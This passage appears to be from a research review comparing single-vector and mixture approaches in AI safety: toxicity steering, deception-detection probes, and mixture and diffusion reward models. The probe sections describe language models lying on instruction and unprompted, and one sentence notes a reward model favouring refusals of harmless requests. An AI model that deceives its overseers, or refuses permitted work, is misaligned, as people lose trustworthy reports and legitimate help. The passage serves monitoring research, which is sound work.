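The proof takes a few lines. Let p_i be the share of toxic texts in cluster i and m_i its center, and let q_j and n_j be the share and center of non-toxic cluster j. The plan sends an amount T_ij from i to j. The shift for cluster i is then

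D_i = (1 / p_i) × (sum over j of T_ij × n_j) - m_i

Multiplying by p_i and adding up over all the toxic clusters gives

sum of p_i × D_i = (sum over i and j of T_ij × n_j) - (sum of p_i × m_i)

Each hole is filled exactly, so the amounts of sand arriving at cluster j add up to q_j. The first term on the right is therefore the average non-toxic activation, and the second is the average toxic activation. In the example, 0.8 × (-7, 1) + 0.2 × (0, -6) equals (-5.6, -0.4).

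This holds for any plan, however sharp or blurry. Clusters can therefore change the steering only if the weights for a particular activation differ from the cluster sizes. In the CHaRS code for toxicity, the weights hardly differ from them. The code uses four clusters of whole-text averages. Their centers are close together but far from the activation of any single token, so all four are about equally distant from a given token. Leaving cluster size aside, the nearest cluster typically got only 1.11 to 1.29 times the weight of the farthest.

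Makarov then ran the original CHaRS code on Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B, and compared CHaRS with adding the difference of means at every layer. Makarov used equivalence tests because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference when it has too little data. An equivalence test succeeds only if the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The methods were equivalent within these margins in all eight tests, which covered both models, two steering strengths and both measures. No confidence interval for toxicity extended beyond a 6.3% difference. In a simpler setup that steered one layer, the two methods produced identical text for about half the prompts.

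Makarov tested only two small models and fitted each method once, so the results don't measure how much the outcome varies between fits. Makarov did not repeat the experiments on Llama and Qwen, where Abdullaev and colleagues reported their largest gains. On Gemma, which both tested, Makarov did not find the advantage over Linear-AcT that Abdullaev and colleagues had reported.

### A sharper mixture

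The identity also suggests how to build a mixture that does differ from the single vector. Makarov clustered tokens instead of whole texts, raised the number of clusters to 32, paired each cluster with only a few counterparts, and concentrated the weight on the clusters nearest each token. The table shows how much toxicity remained at the highest steering strength, relative to the difference of means computed from the same kind of activations.

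| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Granite 3.1 2B |
|---|---|---|
| CHaRS default settings | +2% | +1% |
| 4 clusters, sharp weights | -31% | -18% |
| 32 clusters, sharp weights | -39% | -61% |
| 32 clusters, nearly constant shift | -30% | -29% |

Across different random starts for k-means, the sharp 32-cluster version left 37% to 39% less toxicity on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. Out of 3,000 continuations, the number classified as toxic fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite. The mixture's text was less fluent than text produced with the difference of means at the same strength. But that single vector would need a higher strength to remove as much toxicity, and its text would then be slightly less fluent than the mixture's. The mixture also kept its advantage in toxicity when Makarov compressed the models to use less memory.

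The last row of the table makes these gains hard to interpret. That method uses the same 32 clusters and the same pairing, but it gives every cluster almost equal weight, whatever its size or distance. All tokens get nearly the same shift, as they would from a single vector. In the example with insults and threats, equal weights would change the shift from (-5.6, -0.4) to (-3.5, -2.5), which would reduce threats far more. A developer may therefore get part of the benefit from a better single vector. On Granite, the sharp version clearly beat the nearly constant one, but on Gemma the difference in toxicity was not significant. The two versions differ in two settings, so Makarov could not isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

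The measured gain also depends on the toxicity classifier. The main classifier was trained on the same collection of online comments that Makarov used to fit the clusters. The gain also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma. Makarov suspects that much of the improvement is in profanity and slurs, which are common kinds of toxicity. The overall scores don't show whether a rarer kind, such as veiled threats, fell by as much.

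A broken model can also score as less toxic than a working one. When Makarov combined sharp weights with the blurrier pairing from the CHaRS code, the output collapsed into repeated fragments at the highest strength. At a lower strength on Granite, the text from this version was already degraded, but it scored 36% less toxic than text from the version that worked.

### Probes for each type of deception

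A detector can test more directly whether types need separate treatment, because it doesn't have to move activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to recognize deception in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, then supplied the same factual statement as its response to both instructions. Each probe learned to identify the instruction from the model's activations. The general probe was trained on a simple instruction to act as an honest or a deceptive person. Other probes were each trained on instructions about one of 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery.

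The researchers first trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. They then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| General probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

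The last figure overstates what a developer could achieve. Natarajan and colleagues ran all the type-specific probes on each dataset and kept the highest score. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest measured score would average about 0.75. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the probes were tested on the same examples and would tend to have similar errors. Choosing a probe this way also requires labeled examples of the deception the developer wants to catch, and a rare type may have none.

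One dataset, made up of lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, contributes 30% of the average gain. The general probe's AUROC on it was 0.374, worse than guessing, while the best type-specific probe reached 0.697. On another dataset, in which the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood, the general probe already had an AUROC of 0.984, so there was almost nothing to gain.

Two further checks show that the advantage isn't all luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new test set for each of the 16 types, so the matching probe was fixed in advance. That probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three of 16 probes in eight, compared with three expected by chance.

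Matching probes to types of deception helps, but for half the types at least three other probes did better than the matching one. Many of the named types may not be distinct to the model, because six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores. The counterfeiting probe's scores were different. The synthetic test was also fairly easy, because the model was deceiving on instruction, as it had in training.

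The fairest single-probe baseline would be trained on all 16 pairs of instructions at once, but the main comparison doesn't include one. For commands to household robots, one linear probe trained on two types of danger detected most of the dangerous commands of each type. Natarajan and colleagues report that in nine of ten cases, probes trained on part of a test dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on the rest. Such probes may learn quirks of the dataset, but the result suggests that relevant training examples matter more than the right label for the type.

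### Mixtures of judges' preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that one set of scores explains everyone's choices. *MiCRo* replaces it with a weighted sum of several such formulas, each with its own scores:

P(A beats B) = w_1 × P_1(A beats B) + w_2 × P_2(A beats B) + ...

The mixture weights add up to 1 and can vary with the prompt. Suppose 90% of judges give responses A, B and C scores of 6, 3 and 0, and the other 10% give them 0, 3 and 6. A then beats B 86% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits both figures must predict that A beats C 97.5% of the time, because the gaps between scores add up, but the true figure is 90%. A mixture can fit all three comparisons, which no single set of scores can do.

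*MiCRo* includes a proof that the loss of a single model can't fall below a certain floor when judges belong to different groups. Part of this floor is

2 × ρ × K × V

where K is the number of groups, ρ is the smallest share that any group has, and V measures how much the groups' preferences differ. With two equal groups, V counts with a factor of 2. If one group makes up only 1%, the factor is 0.04. The proof therefore guarantees very little benefit from modeling a rare group separately, for the same reason that such a group has little influence on an average loss.

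The researchers trained several sets of scores on top of an existing reward model, along with a small network that sets their weights. The data did not show which group each judge belonged to. In a second stage, they added a description of what the user cares about, such as humor or scientific rigor, and retrained the weights with 50 labeled examples per attribute. Sets of scores that predicted the observed choices well got more weight. The table gives accuracy on two test sets, HelpSteer2 and RPR.

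| Training data | Test data | Single model | Mixture with fixed weights | *MiCRo* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| A much larger general dataset | RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

The large gain on RPR nearly disappears when the single model has more training data. The researchers also removed training comparisons in which one response was better in every respect, so HelpSteer2 and RPR contained more conflict than ordinary data would. *MiCRo* was given the description of what the user wanted, but the single model was not. A mixture with fixed weights, which also lacked that description, was no better than a single model on HelpSteer2.

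None of the attributes in these tests is safety, but Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) included it in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They took the difference between a reward model's activations for the preferred response and for the rejected one, and found the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a separate reward model. With a small model, the best of 100 directions for humor had an accuracy of 0.964, compared with 0.690 for an ordinary single score. For safety, the best direction did slightly worse than the single score with the small model (0.745 against 0.759) and slightly better with a larger one (0.886 against 0.868).

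Picking the best of 100 directions on the test data favors the directions, so the finding that they still improve little on safety is fairly convincing. This finding also fits Lin and Brown's argument that a single reward model works well for safety if people agree about safety more than about other things.

### Scores with several peaks

A mixture with a fixed number of components may still have the wrong shape. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a reward model that can represent any distribution of scores. It uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, a small network learns to predict the random noise added to human ratings. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores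 that approximate the range of judgments people might make.

The mixture model averaged 66.2 on a set of reward benchmarks. An earlier model, trained on the same data but giving one fixed score, averaged 62.3, and a model that predicts a fixed set of quantiles averaged 64.1. But a model that always outputs a single-peaked bell curve averaged 66.1, so being able to represent several peaks had little or no effect on average accuracy.

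The peaks partly reflect real disagreement among raters. When several people rated the same response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the model's scores formed separate peaks in 38% of cases where the ratings were within one point of each other, and in 63% of cases where people gave both low and high ratings. But the peaks are an unreliable guide to whether any particular response divides opinion, because they appear so often when raters nearly agree.

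Wang and colleagues also used the spread of the scores to make more cautious choices. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean before choosing the most harmless of three responses raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.8%. Leaving out the 30% of harmlessness comparisons with the most uncertainty helped more, raising accuracy on the rest from 74.0% to 78.5%. The spread's main use for safety may therefore be to decide which cases people should review.

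Diffusion models and mixtures of Bradley-Terry models both represent disagreement among judges, not differences between types of failure. If every judge gives the lowest possible safety rating to both a recipe for poison and a blackmail letter, the two responses have identical score distributions, each with one peak, even though they are different types of failure. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, annotators agreed completely on 87% of harmlessness comparisons, which leaves little disagreement to model.

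These methods are still useful when only a few judges notice a danger, because a distribution can keep their low ratings visible. But it can't reveal a danger that no judge notices or show why the ratings are low.

### Separate rewards for separate harms

Scoring each type of harm separately, as the reward model ENCORE does with its ten safety rules, addresses failure types more directly. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ENCORE with several alternatives on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

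| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single score | 66.6% |
| Single score, starting from a stronger reward model | 82.7% |
| One safety rule at a time | 76.4% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten rules, weights set by a network | 86.0% |
| Ten rules, ENCORE's fixed weights | 88.5% |

The models with ten rules also started from the stronger reward model, so the fairest single-score figure to compare them with is 82.7%. Separate scores clearly helped, but mainly when the researchers combined them. Using one rule at a time did worse than using a single score, and a network trained to set the weights did only half a percentage point better than equal weights.

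Part of the improvement may come from richer training data, in which Llama 3 70B rated every response on all ten rules. The single-score models were trained only on which of two responses people preferred. The errors also differ from what we would expect if averaging had hidden rare harms. On the four tasks that call for a refusal, the weakest single-score model scored the safe response higher in 84.5% to 99.3% of cases. It did badly because it also scored refusals higher when a harmless request only sounded dangerous, and it was right in just 13.6% of those cases.

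Group-robust training can protect a minority while keeping a single score. In the example of the 100 judges, ten of whom consider answer A harmful, ordinary training puts A's score 2.2 above B's. That gives the majority a loss of 0.11 and the minority a loss of 2.30. Group-robust training minimizes the higher of the two losses, which is lowest when A and B have equal scores and both groups have a loss of 0.69. The ten objections then count as much as the 90 votes, but they would count just as much if they were careless judges' mistakes.

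A developer who keeps separate scores for the groups can also look for a response that suits both. If the majority scores A at +3 and the minority scores it at -3, A's average over all the judges is +2.4. A more cautious answer, C, that both groups score at +2 has a lower average, but its lowest group score is +2 rather than -3. However, comparisons alone don't put the two groups' scores on the same scale, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change the preferences predicted for that group. *MiCRo* describes an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, that divides preference data into groups, fits a mixture with fixed weights, and optimizes for the minority's preferences.

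### What a mixture needs

A component needs enough examples to be more accurate than the summary it replaces. Makarov fitted the clusters to 2,000 toxic comments, so a type that made up 1% of them would have 20. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n examples is typically about √(2,304 / n) from the group's true center, or 10.7 for 20 examples and 3.4 for 200. If the rare type's center is 5 units from the common type's, the common center would be a better estimate of it than the average of 20 rare examples. Abdullaev and colleagues found that letting each cluster have its own spread did not improve CHaRS, and they suggest that they had too few samples to estimate those spreads.

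The groups also have to match the failures that matter. A developer can name the groups in advance, as with ENCORE's rules and the 16 types of deception, but then an unlisted type gets no component. If an algorithm finds the groups, they may reflect other differences in the data. Makarov's sharp mixture pushed punctuation and words such as "the" 11% to 17% less than the single vector did, but pushed words typical of toxic comments about as much. This suggests that the clusters partly separated kinds of word instead of kinds of toxicity.

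Unlabeled groups pose another risk in reward modeling, because a component can learn the preferences of people who want harmful answers. *MiCRo* recommends checking each component against safety comparisons and switching off any that tends to score the unsafe response higher.

Finally, the system has to choose the right component for each case, and *MiCRo* directly measures how hard this is. Accuracy was 0.921 on RPR and 0.811 on HelpSteer2 when the best component for each attribute was chosen after the fact, but 0.822 and 0.783 when the network set the weights itself. Imperfect routing therefore lost more than a third of the potential gain over a single model on RPR and more than half on HelpSteer2.

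Routing can fail even when detection works. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told unprompted in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine of about 0.5, so they overlapped considerably. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999, and one trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918.

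Luikham also trained classifiers to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. A classifier trained on instructed examples correctly labeled 99.5% of honest responses, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, and it evidently labeled many of the lies honest. A system that used this classifier to choose between specialized probes would often choose the wrong one, although a single general probe could have caught many of the same lies. The result comes from one model and relatively few spontaneous fabrications. A classifier trained on spontaneous examples did much better, so the types could be told apart with the right training data.

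A developer can avoid routing by running every probe and flagging a response if any probe flags it, but this raises the false alarm rate. If each of 16 probes wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15%. To bring the total back to 1%, each probe can flag only about 0.06% of safe responses. If scores are normally distributed, a probe that caught 95% of the harmful responses of its own type at the original threshold would then catch 77%. The loss is smaller when the probes wrongly flag the same safe responses, but probes with such similar scores also catch fewer harmful responses that a single probe would miss.
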